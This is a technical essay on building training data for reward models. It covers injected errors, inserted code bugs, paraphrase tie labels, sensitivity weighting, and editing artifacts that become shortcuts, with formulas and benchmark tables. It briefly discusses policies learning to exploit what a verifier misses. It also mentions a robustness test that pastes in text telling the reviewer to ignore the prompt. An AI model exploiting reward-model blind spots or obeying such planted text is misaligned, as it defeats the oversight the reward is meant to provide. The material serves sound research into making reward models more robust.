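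Harder negatives are also riskier, because a plausible edit is more likely to be true. Suppose a response dates the signing of the American Declaration of Independence to 4 July 1776, and the editor model changes this to 2 August. Most of the delegates did sign on 2 August, so the edit corrects a popular mistake, but the corrected response is labeled as the worse one. In other cases both versions are defensible. Bolivia's constitutional capital is Sucre, but its government sits in La Paz, so swapping the two cities doesn't clearly produce an error. A number that was right when the response was written may also have changed since.

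No prover can settle such cases. A developer could instead require a trusted source that supports the original and rules out the edited version. Finding no support for the edited version isn't enough, since a true statement can easily be missing from one source. (Chi and Wang's test is different, because there a step counts as wrong if the earlier steps don't support it, whether or not it is true.)

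Invented sources need a different kind of pair. One of the prompts suggests citing a "Dr. John Smith of the International Institute of Quantum Studies", who doesn't exist. If the original response has no citations, the pair trains the reward model to penalize citations. It would be better to start with a response that cites a real study and replace only that citation with an invented one, keeping the claim the same.

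If a response's only flaw is an omitted caveat, every sentence in it is true. This is the case for the slow-cooker answer that drops the instruction to boil kidney beans. The closest equivalent in mathematics is PRMBench's missing conditions. Among the flaws that make a solution unsound, the average score was lowest on these, not far above guessing. To keep the length the same, the editor model could replace the caveat with a harmless sentence, such as one about how well beans keep in the cupboard.

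### Bugs that people put into code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model that writes comments on problems in code. For the training data, paid contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The team also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but didn't strictly enforce this.

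The inserted bug makes critiques easier to judge. Contractors who rank critiques of unmodified code often disagree, because they may not know what is wrong with it. When they know about a bug, they can check which critiques mention it. The team trained a reward model on these rankings, then trained CriticGPT against it. When they left out the tampered code, the resulting critics did much worse on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs.

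The natural bugs came from ChatGPT answers that a human rater had already marked down for a clear problem, so the set leaves out natural bugs that nobody caught. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time on inserted bugs, and they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time on natural bugs. Human reviewers did better on natural bugs, so the drop doesn't show that the critic was that much worse on them.

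The errors CriticGPT learned to omit are clearer evidence of a mismatch between inserted and natural bugs. Before the team added a search over several critiques, CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was smaller on natural bugs than on inserted ones. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to omit many types of error that the contractors rarely inserted. Tampering still helped with natural bugs, where CriticGPT had fewer false alarms and fewer misses than a ChatGPT model with comparable training.

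Contractors' bugs were harder for people to find than natural ones, but injected bugs were easier to find in *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests reviews of code that describes computer hardware. Twelve language models missed 28 of 504 real bugs written by language models but only 9 of 504 synthetic ones in the same designs. The synthetic bugs were simple changes, such as a swapped operator, and nobody had tested them against a critic. Difficulty therefore depends more on how a bug was made than on whether it was injected. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates the realism of its injected bugs from 1 to 5, with the lowest rating for open sabotage that has made-up comments to justify it.

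The hardware reviewers' main fault was rejecting correct designs. They rejected 22 percent of them when the comparison used real bugs and 21 percent when it used synthetic ones. Training on more bugs of either kind wouldn't fix this, because a verifier learns to accept correct work from correct examples.

### Injected errors and the policy's own

Developers can also collect the mistakes that a policy makes by itself. These have a realistic distribution by definition, but developers have to locate them, whereas they already know where an injected error is. A common shortcut is to let the policy continue from each step several times and measure how often it reaches the right answer. If it writes "144 − 36 = 118" but later corrects the error and reaches the right answer, 50, that continuation counts in favour of the wrong step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*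 (2026) uses a language model to find such repairs and correct the labels, but that model may also make mistakes.

Li and colleagues report a fairly direct comparison of two reward models, one trained on 12,000 examples with injected errors and plain labels, and the other on 12,000 examples from Math-Shepherd, a dataset of sampled solutions with automatic labels.

| Base model | Injected errors: GSM8K | MATH | Sampled solutions: GSM8K | MATH |
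|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 89 | 54 | 91 | 54 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90 | 54 | 91 | 53 |

Neither source has a clear advantage at this size. However, both models only had to select among finished solutions, which a verifier can do without recognizing every error.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) studied error recognition in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained small models to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained injected errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. They modelled the multiplication errors on real ones so closely that 10,000 random injections reproduced the exact mistake of an ordinarily trained model in at least 95 percent of cases.

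This didn't carry over to natural mistakes. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognized 94 percent of injected errors but only 8 percent of the errors its ordinarily trained counterpart made. On multiplication, gemma-3's recognition rate fell from 83 to 20 percent. Qwen2.5 had the smallest drop on multiplication, from 100 to 78 percent, but it corrected only 40 percent of the natural errors.

Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the injector placing errors at random, whereas a model makes particular mistakes in particular places. A random wrong digit is usually one to which the model assigned low probability, so the model could learn to treat low probability as the sign of an error. This would not help it catch its own mistakes, to which it assigns higher probability. A separate verifier might avoid this problem, but not if it comes from the same pretrained model and also assigns those mistakes high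 probability. The study tested self-correction, not reward models, so it is unknown how much of the drop would remain with a reward model.

Studies of software repair support the same conclusion, though they too train models to fix errors rather than to judge them. *BugPilot* (2025) had coding agents add features to programs and kept the cases in which they accidentally broke existing tests. Training on these accidental bugs gave results 2 percent better than training on deliberate ones, with half as many examples. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 programmers told real bugs from synthetic ones with 55 percent accuracy, barely better than guessing. But realistic bugs may not be enough, because a collection of them can still have too many of one type and none of another, which is how CriticGPT came to ignore some errors.

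A developer can combine the two approaches by collecting a modest sample of the policy's own errors and injecting more like them. *RXSynth* (2026) cites earlier work in which synthetic bugs selected for their similarity to real ones outperformed a larger, unselected set. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (2024) uses both kinds of pair in DPO. For the first kind, the policy samples several solutions, and one with the right answer is paired with one with a wrong answer. For the second, the correct solution is paired with a copy in which the same policy has changed a few tokens in each step.

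Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's mistakes on the policy's own outputs throughout training, whichever errors the developer trains the verifier on. The policy learns to avoid errors the verifier catches, so its remaining errors will increasingly be ones the verifier misses.

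## Meaning-preserving rewrites labelled as ties

Injected errors teach a reward model which changes should lower a score. A developer can also pair a response with a paraphrase and train the model to score the two similarly, so that it learns which changes to ignore.

One way to do so is the tie label. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) use another in *reWordBench*. Their reward model predicts human ratings directly, and they add a penalty on the difference between the two scores. For a response $y$ with rating $s$ and a paraphrase $\tilde y$, the loss is

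$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

The first term fits the rating and the second pulls the two scores together. They set $\alpha$ to 10.

For small score gaps $\Delta$, the two methods work almost identically. The tie loss is close to $\log 2 + \Delta^2/8$, so a tie label acts like a penalty with $\alpha = 1/8$. For large gaps they diverge, because the gradient of the tie loss levels off at 0.5 while that of the penalty is $2\alpha\Delta$ and keeps growing. If a paraphrase accidentally changes the meaning, a good reward model will score the two versions far apart. The penalty then pulls hardest on pairs that should not have been treated as ties.

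With either method, the reward model learns to ignore only what the rewrites change. Suppose that the score is a weighted sum of features, $r = \sum_j w_j f_j$, and that paraphrasing shifts each feature independently and by zero on average. The average penalty is then

$$\alpha \sum_j w_j^2 v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the mean squared change in feature $j$. Training shrinks the weights on features that paraphrasing disturbs and leaves the others alone. Wu and colleagues told their editor model to paraphrase "while maintaining the style". If it obeyed, $v_j$ is close to zero for list formatting, and the penalty does nothing to stop the reward model from favouring lists.

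### How much existing reward models depend on wording

Wu and colleagues built the reWordBench test by altering the prompts and responses of RewardBench in 28 ways, then counted how often reward models still preferred the better response. Nine of the alterations follow fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks. Ten imitate natural noise, including typos, paraphrases and five rounds of translation into Spanish and back. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety.

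The table shows percent accuracy for two models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. The 8-billion-parameter model scores each response separately, and the 70-billion-parameter one compares two responses.

| Alteration | Skywork-Reward 8B: before | After | Skywork-Critic 70B: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks at each end | 91 | 92 | 95 | 95 |
| One word deleted | 91 | 89 | 92 | 90 |
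| Paraphrase | 91 | 75 | 92 | 82 |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets | 90 | 59 | 92 | 59 |
| Answer formats of right and wrong solutions swapped | 95 | 73 | 97 | 83 |
| Comments that call right code "bad" and wrong code "good" | 93 | 22 | 99 | 42 |

Paraphrasing lowered these models' scores by 16 and 10 points, even though it isn't deliberately adversarial like the misleading comments. Swapping the answer formats reveals a flaw in RewardBench. In its mathematics pairs, the right solution always boxes its answer and the wrong one always puts it under a heading, so a reward model can score well by preferring boxes.

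Some of the apparent errors may be correct judgments, because a rewrite can make a response worse. When Wu and colleagues converted "Dolphin and shark" to speech and back, they got "Dolphin in Shark", which deserves a lower score. They checked only a small sample of the rewrites by hand and don't claim that all of them are equivalent. Partly for this reason, they test whether the ranking of two responses stays the same, not whether each score does. If added quotation marks make both responses slightly worse, the better one should still rank higher. Tie training is stricter because it treats any change in the score as a mistake.

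### What training on paraphrases recovered

Wu and colleagues then trained three reward models on HelpSteer2, a collection of rated responses from open-ended conversations. The first used only the original responses, the second added paraphrases as extra examples with the same ratings, and the third used the penalty. The table gives percent accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs and on the altered ones.

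| Category | Standard: original | Altered | Extra examples: original | Altered | Penalty: original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 93.0 | 80.8 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat-Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 67.5 | 54.6 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 85.2 | 67.0 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy from original to altered pairs on Chat and Chat-Hard. On Chat-Hard, though, only about half of the roughly eight-point reduction came from getting more altered pairs right. The rest came from getting fewer original pairs right. On Safety, the penalized model did worse than the standard one on both kinds of pair. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples.

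Using paraphrases as extra examples helped less than the penalty, though the two are closely related. If $a$ and $b$ are the model's errors on a response and its paraphrase, the loss on the two examples is

$$a^2 + b^2 = \tfrac12(a+b)^2 + \tfrac12(a-b)^2.$$

Since both have the same rating, $a-b$ is the score gap. The extra examples therefore already penalize the gap, but with a weight of ½ instead of 10, so the penalty may do better only because its weight is larger.

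More surprisingly, the benefit carried over to alterations the reward model had never trained on. On Chat, the average drop across alterations other than paraphrases fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points. A larger $\alpha$ even made the models more robust to an alteration very different from paraphrasing, which pastes the better response above the prompt and tells the reader to ignore it. Paraphrasing changes many features at once, and other alterations probably disturb some of the same ones, though the paper doesn't test this explanation.

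On Chat-Hard, the penalty nearly halved the accuracy drop for the other alterations but only reduced the drop for paraphrases from 6.6 to 6.4 points. The better response in these pairs often wins on a small detail. If a paraphrase blurs that detail, the original label may no longer be right, and training could not restore the lost accuracy.

### Three ways to build a tie

Crome's tie examples usually place two responses under an unrelated question. Srivastava and colleagues also tried using plain paraphrases, and they tried rewriting the losing response to match the winner's content, then labelling the rewrite and the winner a tie.

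Suppose the winning response is the plain one-sentence answer about sunlight. The losing response opens with "Great question!", uses headings and gives the travel time as eighty minutes. The editor model corrects the time and adds the distance but keeps the greeting and headings. The two responses now contain the same facts in different styles, so labelling them a tie trains the reward model to ignore the difference in style.

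Adding any kind of tie worked better than training on the quality edits alone. Ties under an unrelated question did best on RewardBench, including its Chat-Hard category, while ties using rewritten losing responses did best on reWordBench. An equal mixture of the two didn't come first on either benchmark. Wu and colleagues hadn't yet released reWordBench, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from the description, with 23 of its alterations.

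Srivastava and colleagues object that a paraphrase can change the content by accident, and that the differences it introduces don't resemble the more complex ones that occur when a reward model is used. Rewritten losers have more natural differences, because their style comes from a real response. But the editor model may not match the content perfectly, and changing the content also changes other features. In the sunlight example, adding the distance makes the loser longer. If the loser was originally shorter than the winner, the edit removes a difference in length that training on the tie could have taught the model to ignore.

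An unrelated question avoids both problems because nobody has to rewrite anything to make the tie, so a difference in length survives.

This doesn't explain why rewritten losers did better on reWordBench. The reason may be that ties under an unrelated question contain only off-topic responses, so a flexible network could learn to ignore style in those responses and still reward it in on-topic ones, as with RRM's borrowed responses. A rewritten loser answers the question it appears under, as the altered responses in reWordBench do.

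### Using the edits to weight ordinary comparisons

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, June 2026) edits the winning response in each ordinary comparison but gives the edited version no label. Instead, it measures how much the edit changes the response's score. If the score changes a lot, the reward model is probably relying on style to get the comparison right, so *DynaCF* gives that comparison less weight in training.

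Fixed rules make the edits, without an editor model. In ordinary conversations, the rules remove headings and bullets, cut repetition and filler, and replace confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones. The rules for mathematics and code are more conservative and must keep every number in the response.

Let $m$ be the winner's lead over the loser and $m_k$ the lead of its $k$-th edited copy over the same loser. With $K$ copies, the sensitivity of the comparison is

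$$s = \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^{K} |m - m_k| + \frac{\mu}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[m_k < 0].$$

The loser's score cancels in $m - m_k$, so the first term is the average gap between the winner and its edited copies. This is the same gap that Wu and colleagues penalize. The second term is $\mu$ times the share of copies that score below the loser. The training loss for a batch $B$ is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \omega_i \log \sigma(m_i), \qquad \omega_i = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s_i).$$

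For example, if a winner has two edited copies that score 0.3 and 0.5 points lower but still beat the loser, then $s = 0.4$ and the comparison gets a weight of 0.6. A comparison with no usable edit keeps its full weight.

The effect is easiest to see in the reward model that uses only length, with the longer response winning 80 percent of the time. DynaCF shortens a winner only if it is clearly longer than the loser. Suppose that the edit then removes its whole length bonus $w$. Comparisons won by the longer response get a weight of $1-w$ and the rest keep a weight of 1, so training settles at

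$$w = \ln\frac{0.8\,(1-w)}{0.2},$$

or about 0.56. That is well below the 1.39 of ordinary training and close to the 0.62 that comes from adding $N$ ties to $N$ comparisons. It never reaches zero, because the comparisons regain their full weight as the preference for length fades.

Liu, Miao and colleagues tested the method on two small models. One of their tests, RM-Bench, varies the style of the answers, so that the more elaborately styled answer is right in easy cases and wrong in hard ones. The figures are percent accuracy.

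| Reward model | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 91.3 | 41.3 | 69.0 | 83.2 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 85.5 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 90.3 | 49.8 | 72.2 | 86.9 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 54.4 | 74.2 | 87.5 | 68.0 |

The gain of almost nine points on the hard cases is the clearest improvement. But the smaller model still depends heavily on style. It is right 91 percent of the time when style favours the right answer and only 50 percent when style favours the wrong one. The larger model gained less, and hardly anything on RewardBench 2.

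The weights need to be updated during training because the reward model starts without the preferences they are meant to counteract. When the team computed them only once, before training, the smaller model's overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell to 66.4 percent, below that of ordinary training. Updating them throughout training increased compute by about 12 percent.

Liu, Miao and colleagues also tried training on the edited copies directly, adding them as winners over the same losers. This lowered the average of the three benchmarks from 74.9 to as low as 73.8 percent, which they take as support for using the edits only to measure sensitivity. But those pairs were labelled as strict preferences rather than ties. The paper doesn't compare DynaCF with tie labels or a score penalty, so DynaCF may be no better than either.

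### When the two versions aren't equally good

If a rewrite of the answer about kidney beans drops the boiling step, a tie label teaches the reward model that the missing step doesn't matter.

DynaCF's check might not catch this. In an ordinary conversation, an edited response has to share at least 55 percent of its tokens with the original. Deleting the words about boiling would leave 24 of the answer's 36 words, or two thirds. A good reward model would score the edited answer much lower, and DynaCF would treat that as a sign of dependence on style. This would do less damage than a false tie, because DynaCF would learn less from a good comparison without learning anything false.

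False ties reduce the weight on quality in the same way that valid ties reduce the weight on length. Suppose that a reward model's only input is which response is better, and that the better response wins 80 percent of $N$ comparisons. The developer adds $3N$ ties, but a tenth of them pair responses that differ in quality. Those $0.3N$ false ties lower the weight on quality from 1.39 to 1.00, and the valid ties do not restore it.

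A rewrite can also preserve a response's meaning but break an instruction. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 160 prompts with exact requirements, such as answering without the letter u. If a prompt with that rule asks for two sea animals, rewriting "Dolphin and shark" as "Sharks plus dolphins" makes a correct answer incorrect. The editor model that Wu and colleagues used received only the text to paraphrase, so it could not account for such a rule.

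Precise instructions were the weakest category for all 21 of the leading models that Malik and colleagues list, and the best score was 66.3 percent. Labelling a rewrite as a tie when it breaks such an instruction would make this weakness worse. But a developer could check many of these instructions by running a script on both versions of a response. If only the rewrite fails, it could be used as a corrupted negative instead.

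A tie label for two responses paired with an unrelated question can also be wrong if the question is dangerous and one response is a refusal.

### Style that people care about

Two versions can have the same meaning and still differ in quality. One alteration in reWordBench shortens a program's variable names and removes unnecessary spaces. The program still works but is much harder to read. Wu and colleagues shorten both programs in a pair, so the comparison stays fair. If a developer instead labelled the readable program and its shortened copy a tie, the reward model would learn that readability has no value.

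Lists raise the same problem in ordinary answers, since people preferred them in about 90% of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs. Labelling the list version a tie does less harm than labelling it "worse", but it still trains the reward model to score both versions equally when people prefer one. A policy trained on those scores would get no reward for formatting its answers to be easy to read.

A developer could use the human preference itself as the label. If people prefer the rewrite with probability $p$, the loss

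$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

is smallest when the rewrite leads by $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A tie is the special case $p = 0.5$. For lists, $p = 0.9$ gives a lead of about 2.2 points. For needless jargon, which people chose about 21 percent of the time, the rewrite should trail by 1.3 points. This takes some human judgements for each type of edit, though far fewer than labelling every pair. It also ignores the prompt. A list suits a comparison of five phones better than a letter of condolence, so one value of $p$ for all lists would be wrong in both cases.

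Wu and colleagues' penalty lowered accuracy on the original Chat pairs from 93.6 to 90.5 percent. It is hard to say how much of the lost accuracy came from preferences that people actually hold and how much from shortcuts that happened to work on RewardBench. To separate the two, people would have to compare responses with the same content in different styles.

### Equal answers that aren't paraphrases

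RewardBench 2 has a ties category of 102 prompts that each have several right answers. For example, one prompt is to name a colour of the rainbow, and red and green are equally good answers although neither is a paraphrase of the other.

Malik and colleagues score two things here. Every right answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest right answers. Suppose that two reward models give these scores:

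| Reward model | Red | Violet | Pink (wrong) | Gap between right answers | Gap between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Both models rank the answers correctly, but only B passes the second test. A policy trained against A would gain one point by replacing pink with violet and three more by replacing violet with red. The reward would therefore encourage always answering "red" more strongly than it would discourage wrong answers.

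This makes the category a good check for excessive tie training. A reward model that gives every answer nearly the same score may look very stable on paraphrases, but it won't reliably separate red from pink.

The leading models scored between 67.2 and 90.6 on this category. The model with the best overall average came only tenth on ties, so a model that picks the best answer well doesn't necessarily space its scores well. Models can also improve on ties without being trained on them. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two collections of ordinary preference pairs, separately and together. The models based on Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.4 and 56.0 on ties when trained on a single collection, and 87.6 when trained on both. Combining the collections raised the scores of most other base models by less than ten points, so Qwen's gain may be unusual.

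Scores on ties also correlated less with performance in best-of-n sampling than scores in most other categories did. Malik and colleagues attribute this to their downstream tasks, none of which directly tests this skill. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the category because it doesn't fit a format with one right answer and three wrong ones. Liu, Miao and colleagues report only the Safety category and an overall average, so it is unclear whether DynaCF makes equally good answers score more alike.

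## How the edits themselves become new shortcuts

When an editor model writes the losing response in every pair, a reward model can label the pairs correctly by detecting either the flaw or signs that the editor wrote the response.

Suppose the editor model falsifies the sunlight answer and also tends to replace "about" with "approximately", so the losing response begins "Approximately eighty minutes". The reward model needs some knowledge of light or the Sun to detect that eighty is wrong, but it can detect the word "approximately" without any. If the editor always makes this substitution, both cues predict the label perfectly, and the loss doesn't favour one over the other.

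The word is an edit mark, a trace of editing that is unrelated to the intended change. Other edit marks can include a break in style, such as a polished sentence in a clumsy paragraph, or a contradiction with nearby text, like the mismatch between steps 2 and 3 of the pencil problem. Contradictions are real flaws and deserve a lower score, but a reward model that relies on them to find errors will miss those that a policy carries through to the end.

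### The weight on an edit mark

Take a reward model that sees only the mark and adds $w$ points to any response that has it. If the marked response loses $k$ pairs and wins $m$, the same calculation as for length gives the best weight:

$$w = \ln\frac{m}{k}.$$

The table starts from 1,000 pairs in which the edited response loses.

| Pairs added | Best weight on the mark |
|---|---|
| None | No finite minimum |
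| 10 in which the edited response wins | −4.61 |
| 100 in which it wins | −2.30 |
| 500 in which it wins | −0.69 |
| 1,000 in which it wins | 0 |
| 1,000 ties between an original and a harmless rewrite | −1.10 |

With $m = 0$ the loss is $k\log(1+e^{w})$, which keeps falling as $w$ becomes more negative. Under gradient descent, the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it is still finite after a single pass over the data, but further training always makes it larger.

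Ordinary human comparisons don't prevent this, because neither response has the mark and $w$ cancels from the score gap. The optimum for the mark is therefore the same with 500 edited pairs among 100,000 human comparisons as with the 500 edited pairs alone. Length was different, because the original comparisons in which the longer response won kept its weight from falling without limit. Using several editor models doesn't help either if they all write only losing responses, since each model leaves its own marks and each mark has $m = 0$.

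When a reward model strongly penalizes the mark left by an edit, it learns more slowly about the flaw itself. A pair's gradient weight falls from 0.5 when the two responses score equally to 0.018 when the mark alone puts the rejected response 4 points behind, so the flaw gets about a twenty-eighth of the original training signal.

A developer can instead have the editor model rewrite both responses and damage only one. The editor's mark then cancels within each pair, so training leaves $w$ unchanged. A reward model that already scored the editor's style lower will continue to do so. To push an existing preference back to zero, the developer can edit only one response per pair and have equal numbers of edited winners and edited losers.

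### Clues in the language inference datasets

Researchers in language inference ran into the same problem years earlier. The task is to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read an image caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that the correct label could often be predicted without the premise. A simple text classifier trained on the hypotheses alone labelled 67.0 percent of them correctly, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label.

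The workers relied on habits when writing contradictions. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was not taking money for them. Negation became a sign of contradiction, as did "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many photographs showed dogs. Most of these words were individually rare, so checking for a single suspicious word would have missed most of the problem.

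More capable models of the time relied on the same clues. Of the three that Gururangan and colleagues tested, the best was correct on 93.4 percent of the examples the simple classifier got right and 72.7 percent of those it got wrong.

Replacing the crowd workers with language models made the clues stronger. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral the same instructions as the crowd workers. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses was right 96 percent of the time on those written by GPT-4, 91 percent on Llama-2's and 86 percent on Mistral's, compared with 72 percent on those written by people. One such clue was "swimming in a pool", which GPT-4 used in more than 10,000 contradictions.

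Many of the words that gave the edits away came from the editor model's instructions, so putting sample edits in its prompt is risky. If the prompt suggests citing an invented Dr. John Smith, a reward model may soon learn to give lower scores to responses that contain that name.

SNLI still contains clues to the correct label. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" were the strongest signs of contradiction for a model that saw only the hypothesis.

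### Evidence from reward models

Direct evidence of this in reward models is limited, and the clearest case involves images. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small linear output layer on top of a frozen vision-language model. In their standard method, the winner is a human-written image caption and the loser is usually a copy altered by a script, for example by changing a red fence to a blue one. In one experiment, the losers were instead captions the policy had written for the same images, so every winner was written by a human and every loser by a model.

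The resulting reward model picked the better response in only 36 percent of pairs on Multimodal RewardBench, a test of responses about images, compared with about 68 percent for the standard version. Li and colleagues explain that the reward model had learned to distinguish human-written responses from model-written ones, which misleads it when models have written both. When it chose the best of 16 captions, between 41 and 43 percent of its choices mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 37 to 41 percent of captions picked at random. When the team used the policy's captions as winners and altered copies as losers, accuracy on the benchmark rose to 69 percent.

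This is an extreme case, because the mark covers the whole response rather than just an edited sentence. The trained layer also had only 2,048 weights, and most results come from a single run. But the experiment shows that a mark can push a reward model's accuracy below chance.

Li and colleagues also derive what an ideal, fully flexible reward model would learn when every winner meets the altered copies of other captions. (These comparisons make up seven eighths of their loss.) Apart from a scale factor, the best score is

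$$s^\star(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{\bar q(y \mid x)} + \text{constant},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the response among the originals and $\bar q$ its probability among the altered ones. Nothing in the formula refers to quality. The score ranks responses by how little they resemble an altered response, and it has no finite value for a response that could only be an altered one, which matches the case of $m = 0$.

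In another calculation, each edit turns a correct response into an incorrect one or the reverse, and the original is always labeled the winner. If a share $\eta$ of the originals is correct, the best lead for the correct version is $\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, or about 2.9 points when 95 percent are correct. This lead is limited because the other 5 percent of the labels are wrong. The lead for the response without an edit mark has no such limit, because the edited response loses even when the edit has corrected an error. When only the losers are edited, the mark therefore predicts the labels better than quality does.

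For text, most of the evidence is indirect. *More is Less* (2025) describes safety training with DPO in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones. A linear classifier easily separated the two sets, and the trained model seemed to learn GPT-4's surface style more than safety. Safety was best when the two sets were only moderately easy to separate. The comparison to reward models trained on edited responses is loose, because these responses were not edited and DPO has no separate reward model.

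Corrupted text doesn't always produce a shortcut. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a reward learned from school mathematics depended less on format after the researchers added solutions with corrupted numbers and symbols. Its correlation with format fell from 0.28 to 0.11, and its correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.54. The correlation with correctness had already reached 0.47 before they added the corruptions. Replacing a number by rule leaves little stylistic trace for a reward model to detect, which may be why these edits didn't create a shortcut.

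### How published designs compare

Bharadwaj and colleagues edited only the losing responses, so their training pairs have $m = 0$ regardless of the ordinary comparisons they mixed in.

The test is better designed than the training data. GPT-4o rewrote both responses in each test pair, so a general penalty on its style would lower both scores equally and cancel out. Such a penalty therefore can't explain the improvement on jargon and vagueness, but the test also can't show whether the reward models learned one. The stable RewardBench scores don't settle this, because that benchmark came out before GPT-4o and contains none of its rewrites. Having GPT-4o also rewrite the chosen training responses, without adding the feature, would have removed the doubt but roughly doubled the editing cost.

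Crome does better because it edits in both directions, although filtering can upset the balance. If three degraded pairs remained for every two upgraded ones, the weight would be $\ln(2/3) = -0.41$, which is small compared with the penalties that one-sided editing allows. The ties that Srivastava and colleagues add under unrelated questions push the weight closer to zero, at least for off-topic responses.

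But editing in both directions balances only the marks that both directions leave. Damaging an answer can create a contradiction, as it did in the padded answer about global warming, but improving one rarely does. Each mark has its own $k$ and $m$, so a contradiction can have $m$ near zero even in a dataset with equal numbers of upgrades and degradations. *Competency Problems* (2021) makes the related point that local edits to language data in general remove artifacts only if the editing procedure meets certain conditions.

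Chi and Wang have the most careful design by this standard, because one language model writes out both chains of reasoning and the prover removes the contradiction. But their verifiers transfer poorly to real mathematical mistakes, which suggests that removing the marks of editing isn't enough if the injected errors are the wrong kinds.

### Testing for the shortcut

High accuracy on held-out pairs from the same editor doesn't show that a reward model has avoided shortcuts, because those pairs contain the same traces of editing. When Li and colleagues increased the number of words changed per caption from one to about 14, their reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 82 to 99.6 percent, but its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench rose only from 67.3 to 68.1 percent. The extra edits had made the training task easier without teaching the model much more.

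An easy first check is to repeat the experiment from language inference. The developer trains a simple classifier to predict which responses lose, showing it each response without the prompt or the other response. If equal numbers win and lose, guessing is right 50 percent of the time. A much higher score reveals an edit mark if the classifier couldn't have detected the flaw itself. For example, a classifier that counts words can't detect an error in how long sunlight takes to reach Earth. The check is less useful for padding or vagueness, since those are visible in the response itself. *Data Checklist* (2024) provides similar tests for preference data and found that length carried part of the information about the labels in two collections.

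A mark in the data is only a problem if the reward model uses it. To find out, the developer can compare the reward model's accuracy on pairs that the simple classifier gets right with its accuracy on the rest. A gap like the one in language inference, where accuracy was 93.4 percent on the first group and 72.7 percent on the second, would suggest that the reward model uses the mark, although the first group may also be easier in other ways.

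Gururangan and colleagues warn against deleting the easy pairs. If a developer deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mostly under the other two labels and becomes a clue for them. The researchers recommend balancing such clues across the labels, which in a set of edited pairs means bringing $m$ close to $k$.

A more direct test is to have the editor model rewrite the winning response without changing its quality, then compare the two scores. If the rewrite consistently scores lower, the reward model is penalizing the editing. Li and colleagues ran this test with edits that kept the captions true. Their 2-billion-parameter model scored the original higher 51 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected if editing had no effect. Their 8-billion-parameter model did so only 29 percent of the time, so it didn't have the expected shortcut, but it seems to have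 favored something about the edited versions. A judge that simply chose the more probable text picked the original 91 percent of the time, and a reward model with a similar result would have failed the test.

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tests process reward models with harmless changes to solutions, adding steps, reordering them where the logic allows it, and inserting expressions of confidence, all without changing the final answer. It distinguishes a general rise in scores from a reduced ability to separate correct steps from wrong ones. A model that had learned to recognize signs of editing would show roughly the reverse of the first effect, giving edited solutions lower scores whether or not they are correct.

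As with tie pairs, someone has to read a sample of the edits to check that they really are harmless.

Developers can also keep a second editor model out of training and use it to make test pairs with the same kinds of flaw. If the reward model's accuracy is high on the first editor's pairs but drops on the second's, it has probably learned the first editor's habits. The drop could also occur because the second editor's flaws are subtler, so developers should first check that people find both sets equally hard to spot.

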